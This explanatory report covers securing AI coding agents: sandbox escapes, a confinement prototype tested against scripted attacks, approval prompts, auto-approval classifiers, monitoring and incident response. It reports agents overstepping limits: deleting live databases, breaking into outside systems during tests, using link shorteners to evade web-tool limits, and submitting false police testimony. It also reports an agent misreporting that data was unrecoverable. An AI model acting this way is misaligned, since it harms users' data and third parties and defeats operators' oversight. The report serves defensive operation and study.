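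Google did not patch the Antigravity flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. It reasoned that they were difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a harmful repository. Pillar replied that trusting such a repository is an everyday risk for people who use these tools. Pillar's argument seems stronger, since a sandbox is mainly meant to protect developers when they trust the wrong thing. Antigravity users who accept Google's view still have to decide whether to open unfamiliar projects in it.

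### Checking the object instead of its name

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published flaws in coding agents to one kind of mistake. A check approves a name, such as a file path or a command, but the computer acts on an object, the file or program that the name leads to. With the Windows junctions, for example, a name inside the test folder led to a file in the live project. Commey proposes object-bound confinement, in which software authorises the object and then uses only that object.

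The prototype, called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), handles a request in these steps:

1. The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox whose only way out is a connection to a separate program called the broker. The agent cannot open even its own project files directly.
2. It asks the broker to read a file, run a program or contact a server.
3. The broker works out which object the request leads to and applies the operator's rules to that object.
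4. If the rules call for human approval, the reviewer sees the resolved request. The approval works once, expires after ten minutes and becomes invalid if the object changes.
5. When it acts, the broker checks that it has reached the object it authorised. Any program it starts runs in a further sandbox, built from the same rules.

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks on a small Python project. The tests assumed that the attacker already had complete control of the agent, so they measured how well ZTAC confined the agent, not the model's ability to refuse. Commey also measured how much ordinary work each arrangement allowed, using 46 single operations and 7 longer workflows.

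| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowed list and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox missed some attacks, largely because it left the agent process and its file tools unconfined. The cell stopped all ten attacks that bypassed the broker, all of which succeeded without it. This supports confining the whole agent instead of only its commands.

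The comparison somewhat favours ZTAC. Commey wrote both the system and the attacks, and modelled the command sandbox on the ones vendors ship instead of testing a real product. Eleven attacks targeted the handling of requests and approvals, where the simpler designs had no defences and stopped none of them. Of the other 63 attacks, the command sandbox still failed to stop 45, and ZTAC failed to stop 2.

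Commey also recreated ten publicly disclosed incidents. The command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for a reviewer, so those three depended on the reviewer making the right decision.

Both successful attacks on ZTAC sent a disguised secret to an address the rules allowed. No check on destinations can reliably prevent this. Commey suggests tracking where sensitive data goes, or never giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out, much like Meta's Rule of Two.

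ZTAC added little delay, about 4 milliseconds for a basic request and up to 18 for starting a program. Its restrictions on ordinary work are a bigger obstacle. It failed three of the seven workflows, partly because it doesn't let programs start other programs, which many build tools need to do. It also runs only on macOS, and Commey has not yet tried it with an ordinary coding agent. Operators can apply ZTAC's principle now, but it can't yet replace a container or virtual machine.

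While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself. Seven were confusions between names and objects, the mistake ZTAC was meant to prevent. The trusted part of the program has only about 3,200 lines, written by someone who was looking for this kind of error. Commercial agents and their sandboxes are much larger, so the July disclosures probably don't cover every flaw in them.

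### Keeping the sandbox patched

A sandbox needs security updates like any other software. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for instance, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox even if a user had disabled them in their personal settings.

Claude Code and Codex each come with a command sandbox, so one update can fix both the agent and its sandbox, but pinning an old version keeps both out of date. In the earlier example, the shop's build server ran a flawed agent for 12 days after disclosure. If the shop had relied on the agent's own sandbox to contain an attack during those days, that sandbox would have been out of date too.

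A container or virtual machine from another supplier reduces this dependence, because a flaw in the agent's sandbox does not automatically open the outer boundary. However, the operator then has two products to patch, and the layers can interfere with each other. For example, Claude Code's command sandbox must run in a weaker mode inside some containers, and Anthropic advises using that mode only when something else provides the isolation.

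Isolation can also limit the damage while operators wait for a patch. At the end of October 2026, operators had no fix for the file-reading flaws in the browsers built into Codex and VS Code. A sandbox around shell commands would not have covered those browsers. But running the whole tool in a virtual machine with one project and no production keys would have left little of value for a malicious page to steal.

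Keeping production in a separate cloud account is the control that depends least on the agent's vendor, because the cloud provider enforces the boundary between accounts. An agent that escapes its sandbox on a company laptop still has no access to the live database, unless someone has left a production key on that laptop.

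## Human approval and code review

Even a well-isolated agent can write bad code or misuse access that its task requires. Operators mostly rely on people to catch these problems. A person can check an action, such as running a command, before the agent takes it, or check the agent's code before it reaches production. Both checks are called human review, but they involve different people and catch different mistakes.

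### Approving an action and reviewing a change

Human approval happens at the permission check in the agent's working loop. When no existing rule settles a request, the harness shows it to the person running the session, usually the developer who assigned the task. That person can allow the request once, allow similar requests from then on, or refuse.

When a user refuses a command, the agent usually tries another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that this can feel like overreach if the user objected to the whole idea, not just the command.

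Code review comes later, once the agent has something to propose:

1. The agent saves its changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the main branch.
2. Automated checks run tests and security scans.
3. A reviewer reads the changed lines, then approves them or asks for changes.
4. Someone merges the pull request, and the build and release pipeline puts the new code into production.

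| | Approval prompt | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | A command or tool request | Changed lines and test results |
| Who may refuse | The developer running the session | A colleague with permission to review |
| Who can waive the check | The same developer, by adding a rule or changing mode | A repository administrator |
| What it misses | Bad code in files the agent may edit | Anything the agent does outside the repository |

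The database deletion at PocketOS was a direct request to the hosting company, so it would never have appeared in a pull request. A security flaw in the online shop's checkout code would appear in one, but the approval prompt for that edit would look normal because the developer had asked for edits to that code.

Little is known about whether the same people are good at both reviewing code and responding to permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the two separately, although a developer using a coding agent makes both kinds of decision during one task.

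### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more closely than commands, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

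Anthropic also directly measured attention to permission prompts in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier, a model that judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

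The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. The numbers are small, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot as well.

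Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them. A developer working with live data would probably refuse more dangerous commands. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, because the stakes were the same throughout.

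Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for an alert user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

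Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust in the agent.

Many users no longer see the prompts. By Anthropic's count in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A common rule allows every command that begins with "python", which in practice lets the agent run any code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same rule.

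Developers who turn off approval prompts don't always stop paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the work as a whole is a reasonable way for developers to supervise edits they can undo, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

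### Classifiers in place of the user

Vendors have responded by giving most of these decisions to another model. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans have started in auto mode unless someone has chosen a different default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles each request:

1. The harness allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that the user's narrow rules cover. It ignores very broad rules, such as the one for "python".
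2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. It does not see the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, because these could mislead it.
4. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful. A slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions and makes the decision.
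5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. In a pipeline, where there is nobody to ask, it ends the session.

Auto mode is meant to block behaviours such as searching for other keys after a login error, which is how the PocketOS incident began.

Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

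| Test set | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The second row is the most relevant to accidents, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise it to overwrite a branch's history.

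Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. The false alarms are tolerable because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after each. As with planted instructions, the harm from the roughly two dangerous actions that get through depends on what the agent can access.

Newer test results are somewhat better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic harmful actions, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't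 explicitly requested. Another model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from who uses each mode and for what.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, reviews only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox or other limits. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to decide on three requests instead of 720. In a separate test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far.

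Auto-review's model receives tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but is also exposed to any instructions planted in those outputs. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, though Auto-review still checks the retry and can refuse again if company policy forbids the override. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a security guarantee.

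Neither classifier routinely judges the code that an agent writes inside its own project. That work falls to code review.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its experiment suggests that adding another prompt to a long session is a poor way to get that review. Someone who gets a single request to delete a named database, with a note on whether the deletion can be undone, is better placed to judge the request than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that vendors show in the prompt whether the user could recover from an action.

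Operators also need to watch for vendor updates that change who approves actions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Administrators can set the mode centrally or turn auto mode off.

### The Amazon outages

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

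Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed "user error". The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work.

| What the *Financial Times* reported | Amazon's position |
|---|---|
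| Engineers were using Kiro | Accepted that AI tools were involved, but called it a coincidence |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Did not address this in its published reply |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Called it "brief" and gave no duration |
| The engineers needed no second person's approval | Did not address this directly, but has since made peer review mandatory for production access |
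| AI tools had caused a second disruption | Said that no second event affected AWS, and later that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon |

The two explanations of the cause are more compatible than the dispute suggests. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", while the newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. If both are right, the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and the agent initiated it.

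Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But the engineer running the session gives that authorisation, so it doesn't bring in a second person. Amazon was both vendor and operator and could have changed Kiro itself, but the one new safeguard it named was peer review for production access, which also covers people working without an agent.

Another dispute followed in March, after four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the *Financial Times*' reporting that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. A reported new rule would have required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune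 (2026) that these engineers did not need that sign-off.

In a published correction, Amazon said that only one incident had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

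NDTV, citing *Business Insider*'s account of internal documents, describes a broader 90-day "code safety reset" that requires two reviewers for every change to about 335 critical systems. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial, because the rule would apply to everyone who changes those systems, not specifically to engineers who use AI. Amazon's correction does not mention the reset, so the reset remains a reported measure, unlike the peer review at AWS.

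The most costly of the reported outages may have been unrelated to AI. NDTV reports that Amazon's internal documents attribute 6.3 million lost orders on 5 March to a production change that someone deployed without following the formal documentation and approval process. If that is right, Amazon had a review process, but nothing forced the change to go through it.

### What happens when the volume doubles

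Rules that require more review depend on reviewers having time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI and could not determine how much of the rest AI caused. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

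The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

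The table scales these figures to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming that all the comparisons start then.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review. The number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

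The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but we can infer very little about security from it. Developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and code with a security flaw can work perfectly for years until an attacker finds the flaw. He et al. acknowledge that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or maintainability problems. They studied one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and did not count vulnerabilities.

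Other data also suggest that reviewers are reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. Comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. They have also declined for code with no detectable AI use, perhaps because the same people have to review both kinds.

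Review can be much rarer in open source. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Teams are also using AI to cope with the volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments autonomously. Automated review isn't subject to fatigue, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Passing tests are also weaker evidence that the code is correct when the agent wrote the tests.

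### Review rules for a busy team

An operator can't make an overloaded reviewer read carefully, but it can make sure that nobody merges a change without the required approvals. On GitHub, it does this with a protected branch, which accepts only changes that meet set conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the options, several of which matter more when agents write the code:

| Setting | What it prevents |
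|---|---|
| Required approvals | Merging a change that nobody has approved |
| Approval of the latest push by someone else | Adding unreviewed code to a pull request after its approval |
| Review by code owners | Changing a sensitive file without approval from the people responsible for it |
| A named source for each automated check | An agent with write access marking its own tests as passed |
| No bypassing | Administrators skipping the other rules |

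The last setting is off by default, so administrators are exempt from the rules, and so are agents running under their accounts.

GitHub bars Copilot's cloud agent from approving its own work, and also bars the person who asked for the change from approving it. Otherwise, a developer could assign a task to the agent and approve the result, and GitHub would count this as two parties although only one person was involved. Operators that give other agents their own identities, which is otherwise good practice, have to check for the same loophole. They should also keep agents from using a developer's account to approve another agent's work.

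A pipeline can run new code before anyone has reviewed it, even if the branch is protected. GitHub prevents this by default for Copilot's pull requests by requiring a person's approval before workflows run. It warns that if an administrator waives this requirement, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets that the workflows use. GitHub also advises reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully. A harmful line in one of those files could expose every key the pipeline holds.

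He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can go without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer check. The online shop could sort its changes by the harm they might do:

| Change | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Documentation or wording | Automated checks, with a person reading a sample |
| Ordinary features | One person other than the developer who assigned the task |
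| Checkout and login code | One person who knows that code, plus security scans |
| Permissions, infrastructure or pipeline files | The code owner and a second person |
| Deleting or altering live data directly | Two people approve the exact command and its target |

The sorting should depend on which files a change touches, not on the agent's description of it. Code ownership can do this automatically for the fourth row. The file that lists the owners needs an owner too, or an agent could remove the review requirement in the same pull request that would have needed the review.

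Protected branches don't cover direct changes to live data, because those changes never pass through the repository. The agent should therefore be able to propose such a change but lack the credential to carry it out. Organizations can also make many direct changes reviewable by describing their servers and permissions in files that the pipeline applies after a merge.

Small organisations may not always have two qualified people available. A founder working alone could delay deletions, as Railway did, and review the request again the next morning before it takes effect. In larger teams, a second approval can become as automatic as the first. Requiring a second approval only for the few changes in the last two rows makes it more likely that both people read what they approve.

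When someone publishes a flaw in an agent, the operator also has to consider the code the agent has already written. Patching the agent leaves that code in production, and automated checks or a hurried reviewer may have let it through. Copilot commits under its own name, so its commits are easy to find, and each links to a session log. At a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where agents write most of the code, rereading all of it would be impractical. The team could start with changes to permissions, infrastructure and pipelines that merged while the agent was vulnerable.

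## Monitoring agents, stopping them and restoring systems

Even with narrow permissions, isolation and review, some harmful actions will get through. The damage depends on how soon someone notices and can stop the agent, and on whether a good copy of the data exists where the agent couldn't reach it. The operator has to set up logging, a way to stop the agent and backups beforehand, because it can't log past actions or back up deleted data.

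### What a log has to show

If an agent runs under a developer's login and an order disappears from the online shop's database, the database log may show only that the developer's account deleted it. The developer may have typed the command, or the agent may have run it because the developer asked for it, because it misread the task or because it followed instructions planted in a support ticket. Investigators need five pieces of information to tell these cases apart.

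| What to record | Example at the shop | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own account, the session number and the developer who started it | Who acted, and for whom |
| Request | "Fix the failing discount test" | Whether the user asked for the action |
| Tool call | The full command, its target and the time | What the agent tried to do |
| Credential | The key's reference number, never the key itself | Which permissions allowed it, and what to revoke |
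| Result | One row deleted, or permission refused | Whether it happened |

Records of an agent's actions are usually split between systems. The harness logs the request and the tool call, while the database or cloud provider logs the credential and the result but never receives the developer's prompt. Including a session ID in every call lets someone match the two sets of records later. If a service has no field for a session ID, a short-lived key issued for that session serves the same purpose, because the key's ID appears in the service's log.

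Investigators can learn little about an agent's actions from the prompt alone. Agents at BeyondTrust's customers requested nearly ten commands per prompt. To find a planted instruction, investigators also need the text the agent read just before it acted, so the operator has to keep the full transcript, including file contents and tool outputs. These transcripts will contain customer data and sometimes passwords, so the operator should mask secrets before storing the transcripts, restrict who can read them and delete them after a set period.

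The log should also include failed and refused calls, because an attacker's first attempts often fail. The agent's own account can be wrong, so it can't replace these records. Replit's agent, for instance, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not recover his database.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent with a shell can usually change any file its user can, including the session history that the harness keeps on the same laptop. An agent asked to free up disk space may delete old logs because they are large. An attacker who controls the agent may delete them to hide the attack.

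The harness should therefore send each record to storage in a separate account as soon as the record is created. The credential it uses should be able to add records but not change or delete them. If the harness sends each tool call before running it and the result afterwards, an action that crashes the machine still leaves a record.

Some log systems also give each record a fingerprint, computed from the record and the previous fingerprint: *h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *r*ₙ is the record and *H* is a hash function. Editing an old record changes every later fingerprint. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the fingerprints, so the operator has to keep a recent one somewhere else.

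None of this helps if the attacker controls the harness and makes it send false records or no records. Records from the network gateway, the database and the cloud provide a check on the harness, because the agent's machine does not write them. An alert should also go off if an active agent's log stops receiving entries.

### Ten harmful commands in a million

A complete log is of little use if nobody can find the harmful actions in it. Suppose that the operator's agents run one million commands, of which ten are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of the harmful commands and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

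Out of a million commands, the monitor will flag nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, which is 0.1% of the other 999,990. That is roughly 110 false alarms for every true one. Checking all the alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours. Anthropic's paid testers grew less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, and there is little reason to expect someone reading alerts to stay more vigilant.

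Suppose a share *p* of commands is harmful, and the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of alerts that are real is then *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Catching every harmful command would raise this share only from 0.9% to 1%. To make half the alerts real, the false-alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower.

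It is easier to watch fewer commands. Suppose 20,000 of the million can do serious damage, and eight of the ten harmful commands are among them. The same detector then gives these results:

| | Alerts on all commands | Alerts on high-impact commands only |
|---|---|---|
| Commands watched | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| True alerts | 9 | About 7 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 26% |
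| Harmful commands missed | 1 | About 3 |

The operator misses about two more harmful commands but has only 27 alerts to check instead of 1,009, which is few enough to investigate properly. The two extra misses should be less serious because they come from outside the high-impact group. The comparison slightly favors this approach, since legitimate high-impact commands resemble harmful ones and may cause more false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1% in that group, about 3.5% of the alerts would be real, roughly four times the original share.

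Whether a command is high-impact depends more on its target and effect than on its wording. High-impact actions include using a production credential, exporting a lot of data, changing permissions, and accessing or changing logs or backups. For very rare actions, such as deleting a production database, the operator can alert on every case instead of using a detector. Operators can also plant a decoy key that grants no access. No task requires the key, so almost any attempt to use it is worth investigating.

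The other 980,000 commands stay in the log. The operator can sample them, or search them later with a fast filter followed by a slower check. Anthropic did something similar on a much larger scale after its models broke into outside systems.

### Incidents found months later

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it ran without its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across these transcripts only in August, while assembling material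 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is fairly reassuring, although the reviewer was a model from the same family and may have missed some cases. The earlier scan failed because it did not include the relevant transcripts, and a detector's 90% catch rate likewise applies only to the commands it receives.

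In a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress note that the earliest of the first three incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but did not begin reviewing them for such incidents until 23 July, two days after a competitor disclosed a similar failure.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access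 in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

During a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false testimony about an unsolved murder through a sensitive Philadelphia police form, and nobody noticed for two months, according to Loupia (2026) in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*.

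Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging, though Anthropic already knew about those cases. Keeping the access off seems right, and a company that gives agents production access could likewise withhold each connection until it can detect an agent misusing it.

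Monitoring can also work in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The ten federal practices

A week after Anthropic's October report, three US agencies published guidance on this kind of incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the NSA is the National Security Agency. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, now the government's preferred term.)

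| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Set technical limits on agents<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit and stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents run again |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected<br>9. Inform the government<br>10. Publish information about the incident |

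The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that they are especially meant for models that are unreleased or run with reduced safeguards. The document says only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers (operators), but the NSA's announcement (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt them.

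Much of the guidance on preparation applies directly to an online shop, though the shop can ignore some details, such as the advice on agents copying a model's weights. The guidance recommends limiting each agent to the access its task needs, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway, writing response plans for particular scenarios, and running drills. It also advises organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, which is a sensible assumption after PocketOS.

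The guidance's central definition fits coding agents less well. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. The deletion at PocketOS would probably count, but the same deletion caused by planted text would not, because the guidance treats an attacker's injected instructions as instructions. The distinction is useful for studying how models behave. But an operator with a missing database won't know which kind of incident it has until someone has read the transcript, so the first hour of the response has to be the same for both.

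The agencies also caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors during testing because there is so much data to examine. Narrowing the alerts, as in the example above, gives people time to check the ones that matter.

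### From the alert to a stopped agent

Companies can adapt existing incident response procedures for agents. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives federal agencies separate standard procedures for incidents and vulnerabilities, and the ten practices build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). The main differences with a coding agent are its speed and the number of places where its work may still be running.

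Suppose an agent on the shop's build server starts deleting customer orders at two in the morning.

1. An alert reaches the engineer on duty, with the session number, the command, its target and the credential.
2. The network gateway has already refused the agent's further calls. The engineer freezes the machine it runs on.
3. The engineer revokes every credential the agent used or could read.
4. Before anyone cleans up, the team copies the frozen machine, the transcript and the database's own log.
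5. The team restores the missing orders.
6. Someone senior decides whether the agent may run again, and with what access.

The second step has to be partly automatic. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and no engineer can respond to an alert that fast. A simple limit, such as refusing an agent's deletions after the first ten in a minute, can work without human intervention. The guidance also recommends automated enforcement and a way to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity.

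The stop control also has to work from outside the agent. A stop button in the harness fails if the harness has crashed or an attacker controls it. The button may also stop only the main session, leaving the agent's sub-agents, scheduled jobs and pipeline runs active. Blocking the agent's account and network connection stops more of these, but a request that an outside service has already accepted will usually still go through.

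Freezing a machine is generally better than switching it off, because switching it off erases its memory. Freezing can still leave work half done, such as a database change that has reached only some tables. It makes sense to plan for repairing such changes, but the risk of them seldom justifies letting a misbehaving agent finish.

Revoking an agent's keys can take longer than expected. Some services accept a short-lived token until it expires, even after someone has cancelled the login that produced it. The agent may also have created other keys or accounts. If it shares a key with the company's website, revoking that key takes the website down, so the engineer has to choose between causing an outage and leaving the key active. Giving the agent its own key avoids this problem. The team should disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deletion may remove records the investigation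 needs.

Evidence is harder to recreate than in most software incidents because a model given the same request may act differently the second time. The team needs the original transcript, the model's exact version, and the settings and instruction files as they were at the time. Some companies bring in outside help at this stage. Johnson reports that critics question why OpenAI relied on small research organisations such as METR, rather than established incident response firms, when responding to its agents' July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

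### Backups that survive the agent

In late July 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal web project in about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) retells the account in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

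The agent ran a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, the tool empties a temporary "shadow" database and rebuilds it from the project's saved files. The agent gave the tool the address of the live database instead, so the tool emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of files.

The error affected all 22 tables and deleted users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated files didn't mention them. The agent identified the error and told the developer at once. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and more from other sources, but still had to rebuild parts of the site.

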